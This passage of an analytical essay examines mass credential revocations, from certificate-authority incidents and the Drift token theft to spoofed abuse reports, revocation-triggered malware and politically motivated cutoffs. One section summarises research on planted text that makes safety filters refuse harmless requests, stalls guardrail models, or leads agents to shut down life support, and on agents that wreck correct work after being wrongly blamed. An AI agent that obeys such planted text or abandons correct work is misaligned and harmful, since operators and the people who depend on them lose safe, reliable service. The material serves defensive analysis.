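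Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, found such a fault on 29 February 2020. Domain owners can publish a CAA record listing the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain. When a request covered several domains whose CAA records needed rechecking, the software checked one domain several times and skipped the others. The bug dated from July 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Forces Let's Encrypt to Revoke 3 Million Certificates*. It affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those in use, though Let's Encrypt (2020) told customers that many were duplicates.

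The deadline for revocation was 03:00 UTC on 5 March. Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it doesn't grant exceptions. But Mozilla's policy also lets the certificate authority decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than good, and expects it to explain its decision afterwards. Let's Encrypt could therefore miss the deadline, but it couldn't be sure how browser makers would respond.

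Let's Encrypt chose to miss the revocation deadline. *Let's Encrypt* (jaas), its incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, gives the final count as 1,711,396 certificates revoked on time and 1,336,893 left in place. About 65% of those left, or some 870,000, were still in use. Revoking them would have caused security errors for visitors to a very large number of working sites.

Delaying revocation carried a small risk that somebody had obtained a certificate for a domain whose owner had since barred Let's Encrypt, and could use it to impersonate the site. Let's Encrypt found 445 certificates for domains whose CAA records barred it, about one in 6,850 of those affected, and revoked them first (*2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug*, 2020). Even if all 445 had been harmful, the decision rule for false alarms would justify revoking all 3 million only if a harmful certificate did about 6,800 times as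 much damage as a wrongly revoked one. Let's Encrypt didn't need to revoke them all, because it could identify the 445.

It gave a different official reason for the delay, which was that visitors who saw the errors would look up how to get round them. It said the top search result for Firefox's error message told people to turn off a revocation check, and that most would leave it off and miss later warnings about dangerous sites. This is plausible, but as Let's Encrypt acknowledged, the same reasoning would apply whenever an authority had to revoke millions of certificates. It could therefore excuse a delay even when the fault was serious.

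Let's Encrypt then searched twice a week for certificates that customers had replaced, and revoked those. The last affected certificate was gone by 29 May, 85 days after the deadline. This was possible because its certificates last only 90 days, though short-lived credentials have drawbacks too.

An AI provider that found a minor fault in how it had issued agents' keys could likewise replace the keys before revoking the old ones. It would have even more reason to wait for replacements, because an agent with a revoked key fails, whereas a person can sometimes click past a browser's warning.

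### DigiCert, July 2024

DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, had less time, and its customers were less automated. One way to prove control of a domain is to create a DNS record with a random name that the authority supplies. The rules require that name to start with an underscore, which DigiCert had sometimes left out. Some domain owners, such as No-IP, let strangers create ordinary subdomains, and without the underscore, one of those strangers could in principle get a certificate for the whole domain.

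The fault affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them. SANS, which trains security professionals, called the violation relatively minor and highly unlikely to cause problems.

DigiCert had a commercial reason to meet the deadline anyway. About a month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failures were late revocations. An authority that loses Chrome's trust can hardly sell website certificates, so DigiCert stood to lose far more by being late than from its customers' outages.

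DigiCert warned customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. Many didn't see the warning in time and some took it for a scam, according to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker. Most of the affected customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't replace theirs within 24 hours.

One customer, Alegeus, whose websites give people access to healthcare accounts, went to court. It argued that revocation would lock out millions of users and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits. It also argued that DigiCert was at fault and that a week's delay would harm nobody. On 30 July the court granted a temporary restraining order, which barred DigiCert from revoking certificates until a judge could consider the matter properly, but only those belonging to Alegeus.

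Less than an hour after the court's decision, DigiCert postponed the deadline for everyone by up to 120 hours. The order was probably not the only reason, because DigiCert had already spent hours discussing critical infrastructure with browser makers and customers. Chrome's staff had told DigiCert that they couldn't grant an exception but wouldn't punish it for this delay alone. They later agreed that customers had faced difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure.

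DigiCert meant to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances. It asked them to email their reasons and warned that it would otherwise revoke their certificates on 31 July (DigiCert, 2024). It had no record of who needed more time, because it had originally planned to refuse all such requests. The replies overwhelmed its staff, who stopped sorting them on 1 August and let everyone who hadn't finished replacing their certificates keep them until 3 August. By that evening DigiCert had revoked all 83,267 certificates.

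An AI provider would face the same problem if it cut off thousands of agents and then asked operators to explain why theirs were essential. It would need to know beforehand which agents book couriers and which help run a hospital.

Critics of the delay thought DigiCert had given in too easily. Its standard customer agreement allowed it to revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required revocation, and one critic on Mozilla's tracker asked why it hadn't quickly raised this in court. Another argued that it should have revoked everything before telling anyone, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would have met the deadline, but patients would have had no warning before they were unable to log in.

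The critics' argument is stronger for future cases. If customers expect extra time whenever they ask, they have little reason to automate, and the next revocation may involve certificates that criminals are already using. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of meeting slides, quotes a warning that customers could use court orders "en masse" to avoid security rules. The slides suggest that certificate authorities should oppose such orders in court and publish the names of offenders.

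I don't think this settles what DigiCert should have done in July 2024.

The rule has to deter delay in general, but the people who would have lost access that week had no say in how DigiCert's customers managed their certificates. DigiCert's report gives no estimate of the risk to the public from leaving the certificates in place for four more days, although one commenter asked for one.

### The Drift tokens, August 2025

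The third mass revocation was rushed because thieves already had the credentials, not because of an industry deadline. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. To record conversations and look up customers, Drift held tokens for those companies' accounts with other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

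The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's security teams date the thefts from Salesforce accounts to 8–18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of accounts.

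The companies cut off Drift in several steps, each wider than the last.

| Date in 2025 | Cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift |
| 28 August, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disables its connections to all Salesloft products |
| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked Drift's email tokens and disabled that connection |
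| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline everywhere |

Delay was much more dangerous here than in the certificate cases because the thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that would let them break into more systems. Early measures were also too narrow. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but Google then found that the attackers had used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Salesloft's *Trust Center* dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline.

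Drift's customers lost the chat agent on their websites for 11 days, and some of the agent's connections to other services took longer to restore. Most of these customers had probably not lost any data, but their tokens were in the same store as the stolen ones, so leaving them active would have been reckless.

The case for cutting off Salesloft's other products is weaker. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) stated on 28 August that investigators had found no malicious activity in those connections. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) shows that the connections stayed disabled for about ten days, until 7 September. Sales staff could still phone and email customers, but their work no longer appeared in Salesforce, some automated rules stopped, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable.

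Salesforce's wider cutoff on 28 August was a reasonable precaution at the time. The attackers had been inside Salesloft's code repositories, and Google had just shown that the first estimate of the damage was too low. Salesforce couldn't know that the other products were safe, and Salesloft had an interest in playing down the danger. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later found nothing worse than limited reconnaissance around those products.

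Some dependents kept running on old data. Salesloft assured customers that its AI agents were "not impacted", because they could use the data they had copied from Salesforce before the cutoff. An agent that summarises deals could produce a fluent summary that was a week out of date. This may be riskier than an agent that fails, since a salesperson who sees an error message knows to check.

The two systems had run separately for ten days, so their records still didn't match when the connection was restored. Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile them before turning synchronisation back on.

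The cutoff also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Orum, which makes calling software for sales teams, connects to both services. Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) warned customers who used the services together that they might see errors, and offered to help them set up another connection. In VERA's terms, Orum had lost nothing, because nobody had withdrawn Orum's authority. A graph of delegations can show who is still allowed to act, but a company also needs to know whose data and services each agent uses.

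Even the company that runs a service may not know what else depends on it. When Salesforce retired an internal service on 24 July 2026, it also removed network access shared by the service that connects AI agents to its marketing software. Connections failed for about six hours. Salesforce first found that a configuration change was blocking traffic, and later found that retiring the internal service had caused the problem.

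## Attackers who provoke the revocation of someone else's agent

In most cases so far, the people who ordered a cutoff were trying to stop a real or suspected danger, and the harm to others was a side effect. An attacker can also cause that harm on purpose. If a defender cuts off anyone who shows a particular sign of danger, an attacker can get someone cut off by making them show that sign.

An attacker can get someone else's agent revoked by faking the origin of hostile traffic, submitting false evidence, releasing real evidence at a damaging moment, or tricking the agent into misbehaving.

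### Cheap attacks and fast cutoffs

If each attempt costs a and has a chance s of causing a cutoff, the attacker spends an average of a ÷ s per cutoff. Suppose a rival shop places $20 orders with hidden instructions in the delivery note, and one order in ten gets the bookshop's courier account closed. Each closure costs the rival $200 on average, while the bookshop loses $500, as in the earlier example. The rival can probably also return the books, which would reduce its cost.

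Attacks like this also make a detector less reliable for everyone. In the earlier invented example, one detector flagged 99 harmful agents and about 10 harmless ones, a precision of 91%. If attackers make another 1,000 harmless agents show the sign it looks for, precision falls to 99 ÷ 1,109, or about 9%. A provider that measured its detector before anyone tried to fool it would still think its precision was 91%.

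Fast cutoffs help the attacker because false evidence doesn't have to hold up for long. A forgery that a reviewer would spot in ten minutes still works against a provider that acts within a second. An automatic rule is also predictable, so an attacker can practise on their own account until they can trigger it every time.

Some designers want cutoffs to act faster and stop more agents at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, would make revoking one credential invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Hardware such as NVIDIA's Sentry could carry this out, and NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Such cutoffs would be valuable against an agent that resists being switched off. But an attacker who fooled the system once could stop the victim's agent and all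 its sub-agents before a person had looked at the evidence.

Short suspensions limit the harm from a single false alarm, but they help less against an attacker, who can keep triggering false alarms. If each suspension lasts 15 minutes and each attempt costs one cent, an attacker can keep the bookshop's agent offline for a whole day for 96 cents.

### Forged traffic from Tor relays, 2024

The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through several volunteer-run servers, called relays. Many volunteers rent these servers from hosting companies, which may suspend a customer whose server seems to be attacking other machines.

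On 20 October 2024, complaints began to arrive that Tor's directory authorities, the servers that keep the list of relays, were scanning other networks. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), an attacker was sending connection requests with the addresses of Tor servers forged as the sender. Automated systems that looked only at the sender's address then complained to hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. The Tor Project thinks the attacker wanted these complaints to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists.

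Very little traffic was enough to produce a complaint. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), a thread on the Tor Project's forum, one participant reported that Hetzner had forwarded a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days. An operator called Marie lost ten servers at once at the hosting company IONOS. A different company shut down another operator's relay without notice.

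The attack did limited damage, though. The Tor Project says it took only a few relays offline and had no effect on Tor's users, although one participant pointed out that most operators weren't on the mailing list, so the true number could be higher. Marie, whose servers cost about €1 a month each, found it easy to set up new ones and thought IONOS might have had other reasons for closing the old ones. For many operators, the main harm was probably the time they spent explaining themselves to their hosts.

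On 7 November, volunteers and outside security researchers traced the forged traffic to its origin and got it shut down, but at least one participant still saw forged packets afterwards. Roger Dingledine warned in the same thread that anyone could repeat the attack from a hosting company that lets customers send traffic under other people's addresses. Hosting companies can filter out such traffic, but an attacker only has to find one that doesn't.

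The people who complained could have avoided most of the false alarms by waiting for a completed connection before complaining. A server answers a connection request by replying to the sender's address, and the connection opens only if that address responds correctly. Someone who forged the address normally never sees the reply, so they can't respond correctly. But some real scanners don't complete connections either, so this rule would miss them.

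Checking that the alerts were authentic and recent would have helped less. Ghifiardi's test system does this, rejecting forged, replayed or old alerts before it revokes anything. An age limit would have stopped hosts from forwarding complaints about old scans after the attack was over. But many of the complaints came from a real company reporting what its sensors had recorded, so verifying its identity wouldn't have exposed the forgery.

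Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who analysed the attack, asked other network operators to treat that company's reports as spam until it understood that senders' addresses can be forged. In *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024), a fellow operator replied that he already discarded complaints from any network that didn't answer requests for more information. This had removed nearly all the worthless reports and left him able to deal with the real ones. But this informal penalty punishes the company that believed the forgery, not the forger. If the company later detects a genuine attack, the operators who have blocked it won't see the warning.

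Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose that each AI agent sign its actions with a private key, which would be stronger proof of identity than an address. They prove that somebody without the key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures. A fake booking in the bookshop's name would then fail the courier's check.

Penalties for false reports may work badly among agents if, as Ramil and colleagues also assume, an attacker can register new agents at almost no cost. If a provider bans one agent for lying, its owner can send the next complaint from another. Three agents that confirm one another's story may also belong to the same person. The provider could require a deposit from everyone who files a report, but that might deter a small shop from reporting a real fraud.

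### A forged key, 2017

Certificate authorities have to revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours if its private key has leaked. Hanno Böck had reported several leaked keys and wondered how carefully the authorities checked them. *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (Böck, 2017) describes how he tested two of the largest authorities, Symantec and Comodo.

Böck used certificates based on RSA, a common type of encryption. Each certificate includes a public key that anyone can read, and its owner keeps the matching private key in a file that usually also contains a copy of the public key. Böck forged files that combined the correct public key with private numbers that didn't match it, so the files couldn't be used to impersonate a site.

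He ordered free test certificates for two of his domains, one from Comodo and one from Symantec. He then reported the forged keys together with ten real leaked keys he had found on a public website. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the forged key, but Symantec revoked the certificate it had issued.

Böck had harmed nobody else, but he thought Symantec would very likely have revoked other people's certificates on the same kind of evidence. One test can't show how often such an attack would have succeeded. But Lifehacker reported that Symantec admitted to a gap in how it matched keys and said it had corrected the procedure immediately.

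Symantec also made the mistake hard for an owner to discover. It first told Böck, as the domain owner, that it couldn't process his order, then sent him a message about a cancellation request. Meanwhile, he told Symantec under his own name that the key was faulty. When he asked as the owner why the certificate was gone, support staff still answered that the key "was compromised". Symantec never said where it had got the key, so an ordinary owner would have had nothing to check the claim against.

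A proper check is simple. An RSA private key includes two large prime numbers, p and q, and their product N is part of the public key, so the authority can multiply p by q and see whether the result is N. But most of the instructions Böck found online compared only the public parts, as did a function in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Alternatively, the authority can ask the person to sign a message with the private key, which proves possession without revealing the key. *how to responsibly misissue a cert* points out that an ordinary certificate request already carries such a signature, so a researcher can use one as proof and then destroy the key. In the comments under Böck's article, one reader argued that people should sign the revocation request itself with the key. Another comment noted that ACME, the protocol Let's Encrypt uses, already allowed this.

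However, strictly requiring the private key can prevent real victims from getting a certificate revoked. Somebody apparently compromised the registry for .tg, Togo's domain ending, and obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for google.tg. Google regained the domain, but it had never had the certificate's key, and its servers didn't support any of Let's Encrypt's methods for confirming control of a domain. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificate after reviewing Google's other evidence and consulting outsiders.

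Ryan Sleevi told this story in reply to *How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (Rowley, 2018), a post on a Mozilla mailing list. He warned that a rule requiring the key, or one of the authority's preferred tests, would have prevented that revocation. Weaker proof is also dangerous, because if control of an IP address were enough, anyone who shared the address could revoke other people's certificates.

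Many agents use a plain secret key, which works for anyone who has a copy. A former contractor who kept the bookshop's key could send it to the AI provider and report it as leaked. The evidence would be genuine, and the provider would be right to revoke the key, since the contractor could also use it. But the contractor would choose when to report it, and could pick a busy time such as the Friday before Christmas.

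### Trustico's 23,000 keys, 2018

Trustico sold website certificates that other companies issued. On 2 February 2018 it asked DigiCert, which had taken over Symantec's certificate business, to revoke all of the roughly 50,000 certificates that customers had ordered through Trustico. DigiCert refused because it thought only the customers could make that decision, unless somebody showed that their keys had leaked.

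According to Rowley, who worked at DigiCert, Trustico then said that it held the private keys and that the certificates were compromised, in an attempt to trigger the 24-hour rule. DigiCert asked for proof, and on 27 February it received a file with about 23,000 private keys. DigiCert (2018) said that this gave it "no choice". It confirmed that the keys matched, emailed the customers and prepared to revoke their certificates the next day. It left the other 27,000 or so certificates in place because nobody had shown that their keys had leaked.

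A customer in the discussion explained how Trustico could have had the keys. Its website offered to generate a private key for the buyer, and the company had apparently kept copies.

This may not have been an attack. Zane Lucas of Trustico denied that any keys had been compromised or that Trustico had ever said so. He wrote that Trustico no longer trusted Symantec's systems and had wanted to move its customers off them. It had planned to replace their certificates automatically, but its system failed that day. Trustico and DigiCert were also in a dispute, and by his account DigiCert had ended their contract on 25 February. Whatever Trustico intended, thousands of customers had about a day to deal with a revocation they hadn't asked for.

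DigiCert passed the test that Symantec had failed in 2017, but this didn't help the customers because the keys were real. Revoking was probably still right, since Trustico had sent the keys by email and DigiCert didn't know how Trustico had obtained them or who else had copies. A penalty for false reports wouldn't have helped either, because the keys proved the report true. DigiCert's main threat against a reseller was ending its contract, and it had already ended Trustico's.

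The 24-hour rule applied equally to keys that one company had emailed to another and keys that criminals were already using. If DigiCert had been free to judge the danger, it could have given customers time to replace their certificates before revoking them, as it did when it missed its 2024 deadline. But Sleevi warned that an authority with that freedom could also refuse revocations it ought to make. It might do so to keep a large customer happy, for example.

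Agents would be safer if no single company held so many keys. If each of the 300 bookshops created its own key and the vendor never saw it, a quarrel between the vendor and the AI provider couldn't expose all the keys. But each bookseller would then have to look after a key, and some would lose theirs.

### Text that makes a safety filter refuse

Even without real or forged evidence, an attacker may be able to change how the victim's AI system behaves. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short texts that would make safety filters refuse harmless requests.

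They started with an obviously harmful request and let a program change it step by step, keeping versions that were shorter and less suspicious but still triggered a refusal. The harmless requests included general questions, maths problems and programming tasks. These are the results when the text came at the end of the request:

| Filter or model | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests refused |
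| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's internals | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing (text made for Llama Guard 3) | 0.7% |

Llama Guard 3 is an open-weight filter, so anyone can study its internals. It was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard, perhaps because its developers worked harder on catching harmful requests than on preventing false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better because it reasons before answering, but they didn't test that explanation. All these models are now old.

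To use the text that triggers refusals against somebody, an attacker has to get it into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template saved on the victim's computer. Anyone with that much access could break the program instead, but a stream of refusals is harder to diagnose because it looks like an overcautious filter.

The researchers tried two existing defences. These made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and refused more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers advise protecting the computer and investigating any sudden rise in refusals.

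Some attacks don't require access to the victim's computer. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and outsiders can often add to it. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document could make a system refuse a particular question, although the documents its new method produced were easy to detect. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) used planted text to draw the model's attention away from the user's question and towards a dangerous request, which the model then refused.

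Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in *From Shield to Target*. Some agents have a guardrail, a second AI model that checks each action before the agent takes it. The researchers planted text that imitated the guardrail's own safety analysis in material the agents read, and the guardrail kept extending the analysis. On eight models, it wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In a system of several cooperating agents, a check took up to 148 times as long. Agents that shared the guardrail also had to wait, even if they had never seen the planted text.

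An operator can set a time limit for each check but then has to decide what happens when the guardrail exceeds it. Letting the action go ahead gives the attacker a way past the guardrail, while blocking it lets the attacker stop the agent whenever they like. More capable models didn't solve the problem, and some got stuck for longer because they followed the planted structure more closely. A broader filter creates a similar problem, according to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), because it refuses more harmless requests and so gives an attacker more refusals to exploit.

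In all these experiments the victim lost answers or time but kept its credentials. A provider that automatically suspended any account with many refused requests would let an attacker use the same trick to get the victim suspended.

### Agents tricked into breaking a rule

Planted text can also get an agent to do something its operator has forbidden. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested this in simulations where the forbidden action was shutting down life support. The result depended heavily on how the agent's instructions described the source of the text. GPT-5.6 Luna shut down life support in all 16 runs where the source was described as trusted, 10 of 20 where it was described as a peer, and 4 of 17 where it was described as untrusted. Grok 4.7 obeyed one version of the text in all six runs where the source was described as trusted and in none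 of the six where it was described as a peer.

A false accusation may be enough to provoke a revocation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after being wrongly blamed for a fault. A rival could complain to the bookshop's agent about a correct booking, wait for the agent to cancel it, and then report the cancellation to the courier as abuse.

That the provider or platform would then revoke the agent is still an inference. The experiments on planted text and false accusations tested only whether agents misbehave. Ghifiardi's system did cut off a legitimate agent for using a planted key, but the defender had planted it. The Tor, Symantec and Trustico cases involved servers and certificates, so applying them to agents is also an inference. Tricking an agent is the most plausible route, because every part of it except the revocation has worked in tests.

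This attack is also the hardest to defend against. The alert is authentic and recent, and if the agent signs its actions, the signature proves that it made the bookings. A second monitor watching the same actions will raise the same alert. To clear the bookseller, a second source has to show what caused the bookings, for instance with a record of everything the agent read before it acted. The courier could then find the hidden instructions in the rival's delivery note.

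Such a record would contain customers' names and addresses, which the bookseller may not be allowed to share. A dishonest operator could also plant instructions in text that its own agent reads and blame somebody else. Even an honest bookseller would have to accept a suspension until somebody fixes the agent, because an agent that one delivery note can trick is unsafe to run.

### Malware that punishes revocation

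Some attackers try to prevent a revocation by threatening to do damage if it happens. In November 2025 a new version of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that the worm had infected 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. It stole developers' credentials, published them on GitHub and used them to infect more packages.

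GitLab (2025) analysed a worm's code and reported that the worm would destroy the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted the worm's data stores or npm revoked the stolen tokens in bulk, thousands of people could lose their files at once. GitLab predicted this from the code and didn't report that it had happened.

Unit 42, a security research team, describes the trigger differently. It says the malware tries to wipe the user's home directory if it can't find credentials or any way to send data out. That could happen on a newly infected machine with nothing to steal, even if nobody has revoked a token. The descriptions overlap, because a revoked token no longer works, but if Unit 42 is right, a mass revocation might add less to the damage.

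Later malware was clearly aimed at revocation. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes an incident with a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, in which a background program checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked. If anyone had revoked the token, the program would have deleted the developer's home directory.

A worm that spread through the keyv and cacheable packages in August 2026 checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that once GitHub rejected the token, the worm would run whatever instructions the attackers had supplied. The attackers could change these instructions at any time, so nobody could predict what revoking the token would do. They had also added configuration files for AI coding agents to the source code, and these could start the malware when somebody opened the folder.

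Marinho advises disconnecting the infected machine first, then saving the evidence, removing the malware and revoking the tokens last. Disconnecting is safe in this case because a rejection from GitHub triggers the trap, and a disconnected machine gets no reply. It might not be safe with the November 2025 worm because, if GitLab's description is right, losing contact with GitHub and npm triggers that one. The defender therefore has to know which version is on the machine before choosing the first step.

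GitHub and npm are in a harder position than the machine's owner, because they can revoke tokens but can't disconnect or clean their users' computers. An automatic system that revokes every leaked token it finds would trigger the trap without anyone knowing it was there. Waiting is also risky. The August worm used stolen npm tokens to spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours.

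A service might avoid both harms by restricting a stolen token instead of revoking it. The token would still pass the malware's check, but the service would refuse to publish or change anything with it. This would work only until attackers began checking for the restriction.

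## Political use of cutoff powers against critics and opponents

An attacker who wants to shut down someone else's agent has to trick the provider into doing it, whereas an official can order the provider to do it or threaten the provider until it complies. Better detectors and narrower cutoffs do not protect a critic who is the intended target.

### Formal orders, informal pressure and selective enforcement

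Suppose that, a week before an election, the bookshop's AI agent invites customers to a reading of a book that embarrasses a minister. The minister could obtain a formal order requiring the AI provider to close the shop's account. An order has to come from some authority under some law, so the bookseller can usually find out who is responsible and challenge it. That helps her less if the law is very broad or the courts side with the minister.

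Informal pressure leaves fewer traces. An official might phone the provider and mention its pending application to build a data centre. If the provider then closes the bookseller's account under its own terms of service, she gets a standard notice and may never learn about the call, since the provider has little reason to tell her.

In selective enforcement, the bookshop has broken a rule, but one that the provider usually ignores. If the provider forbids bulk political email and 1,000 customers send it, closing only the bookshop's account is technically correct, and an appeal that looks only at the bookshop's conduct will fail. To prove bias, the bookseller would have to know how the provider treated the other 999 customers, and only the provider has those records.

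### Smart Voting, 2021

The Russian authorities and the companies they dealt with used something like all three routes against Smart Voting, a campaign run by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. For the parliamentary election of 17–19 September 2021, the campaign told voters which candidate to back in each district to unseat politicians aligned with the Kremlin. Supporters could get its recommendations from a website, a phone app or a bot (an automated account that answers messages) on the messaging service Telegram. Such a bot can be much simpler than an AI agent, but its operator depends on the platform in much the same way.

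The authorities started with formal measures. They outlawed Navalny's organisations as extremist in June, and a Moscow court ordered Google and the Russian search engine Yandex to drop the phrase "smart voting" from their results. Roskomnadzor, the media regulator, blocked the campaign's website on 6 September, according to DFRLab's *Navalny’s “Smart Voting” election campaign undermined by fake apps and Telegram channels* (2021). Meduza (2021) reported that court marshals went to Google's Moscow headquarters to demand that it obey the search ban. Apple and Google nevertheless kept the app in their stores.

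Pressure on Apple and Google to remove the Smart Voting app grew just before the vote. On 16 September a deputy head of Roskomnadzor said the companies could face fines, and their representatives attended a meeting at the upper house of parliament without making their position clear, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Russian officials reportedly warned that they would treat a refusal as interference in the election, and DFRLab says the authorities also threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Apple and Google removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

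The official justification was that the app served a banned extremist organisation. Apple seems to have given the same reason. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Navalny's ally Ivan Zhdanov had posted a screenshot of what appeared to be an email from the company citing the extremism designation. *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) quotes another ally, Leonid Volkov, accusing the companies of having "caved into the Kremlin's blackmail". Volkov's account fits the timing better, because the designation was three months old and the companies acted only after the threats.

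Telegram then removed the campaign's bot. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, cited a Russian rule against campaigning during the vote and said he was following Apple and Google, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Messenger Blocks Navalny Bot During Russian Election* (2021). Telegram had announced limits on all bots connected with election campaigns, but the limits hurt Smart Voting, a tactical-voting campaign, more than the ruling party. The ruling party's supporters already knew whom to vote for, while Smart Voting's supporters had to look up a name.

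The cutoffs probably made the recommendations harder to find without suppressing them. The campaign had published its list on 15 September, and it was still on Google Docs and YouTube when the app disappeared. But fake Smart Voting apps and Telegram channels were also circulating, and removing the official versions may have sent some voters to the fakes. Nobody knows how many votes this changed.

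An appeal would also have come too late to do much good. Even if a court had overturned the removal within three days, which would have been remarkably fast, the polls would already have closed. A three-day suspension that would be fairly mild for a bookshop can easily amount to a permanent one for an election campaign. An official can therefore silence a campaign with a cutoff that wouldn't survive in court, as long as it lasts until the polls close.

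### Ukrainian bots on Telegram, 2024

Telegram's next such dispute was much harder to interpret. On the evening of 28 April 2024, Telegram blocked several official Ukrainian bots, including those of military intelligence, the security service and the digital ministry. Ukrainians used some of them to report the positions of Russian troops and equipment. Telegram restored the bots the next day, according to Reuters' *Telegram unblocks chatbots used by Ukraine's security services*.

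A Telegram spokesperson attributed the blocking of official Ukrainian chatbots to a "false positive" but gave no details, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Telegram mistakenly blocks official Ukrainian chatbots that help countering Russian aggression* (2024). Ukrainian military intelligence called the decision unjustified and contrary to Telegram's rules and public statements. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Ukrainian lawmaker Yaroslav Yurchyshyn suggested the Russian security services were involved.

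Telegram may also have blocked the bots as ordinary rule enforcement and later regretted it. Online.UA's *Media reports Telegram mistakenly blocked Ukraine's official chatbots* says Durov had warned that he would ban bots that collect coordinates for strikes. A bot that asks where Russian tanks are parked nearly fits that description, so a detector built to enforce the ban might well have flagged it.

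The public facts don't show which of these explanations is correct. Telegram blocked several similar bots in one evening. A faulty detector would do that, but so would an employee applying Durov's ban or working from somebody else's list. An attacker might also have reported all the bots at once to get them blocked. Telegram restored the bots quickly, which fits a mistake slightly better than a deliberate policy, but it could have backed down because Ukraine complained publicly.

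Telegram could have cleared up much of this by publishing which rule the bots had triggered, who had complained about them, and whether it had also blocked Russian bots that did the same job. Without that information, even an honest mistake looks political to the people it hurts, and a company that has given in to pressure can call the block a false positive.

### The prosecutor's email, 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States and Israel don't belong to the court, and the administration says the court has no authority over either country. The administration later sanctioned judges and other prosecutors over the court's investigations in Palestine and Afghanistan, bringing the total to 11 people by the end of the year.

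The order was formal, but it targeted people and left American companies to work out which services to switch off. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, an Associated Press report (Quell, 2025), cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft has since given several accounts. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. This doesn't contradict Quell's report, since Microsoft could have cut off one man and continued to serve everyone else. In heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". The spokesperson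 didn't say who had excluded him, and the court declined to comment.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the decision was "the ICC's", not Microsoft's. When one MP objected that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account, Milward answered that the court could switch its users on and off, just as Parliament could, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct this evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' summary of The Register's reporting, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

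The correction makes it likely that Microsoft played a larger part than Milward had claimed. It doesn't show who disabled the account, or whether the court agreed to this because it feared losing all its Microsoft services.

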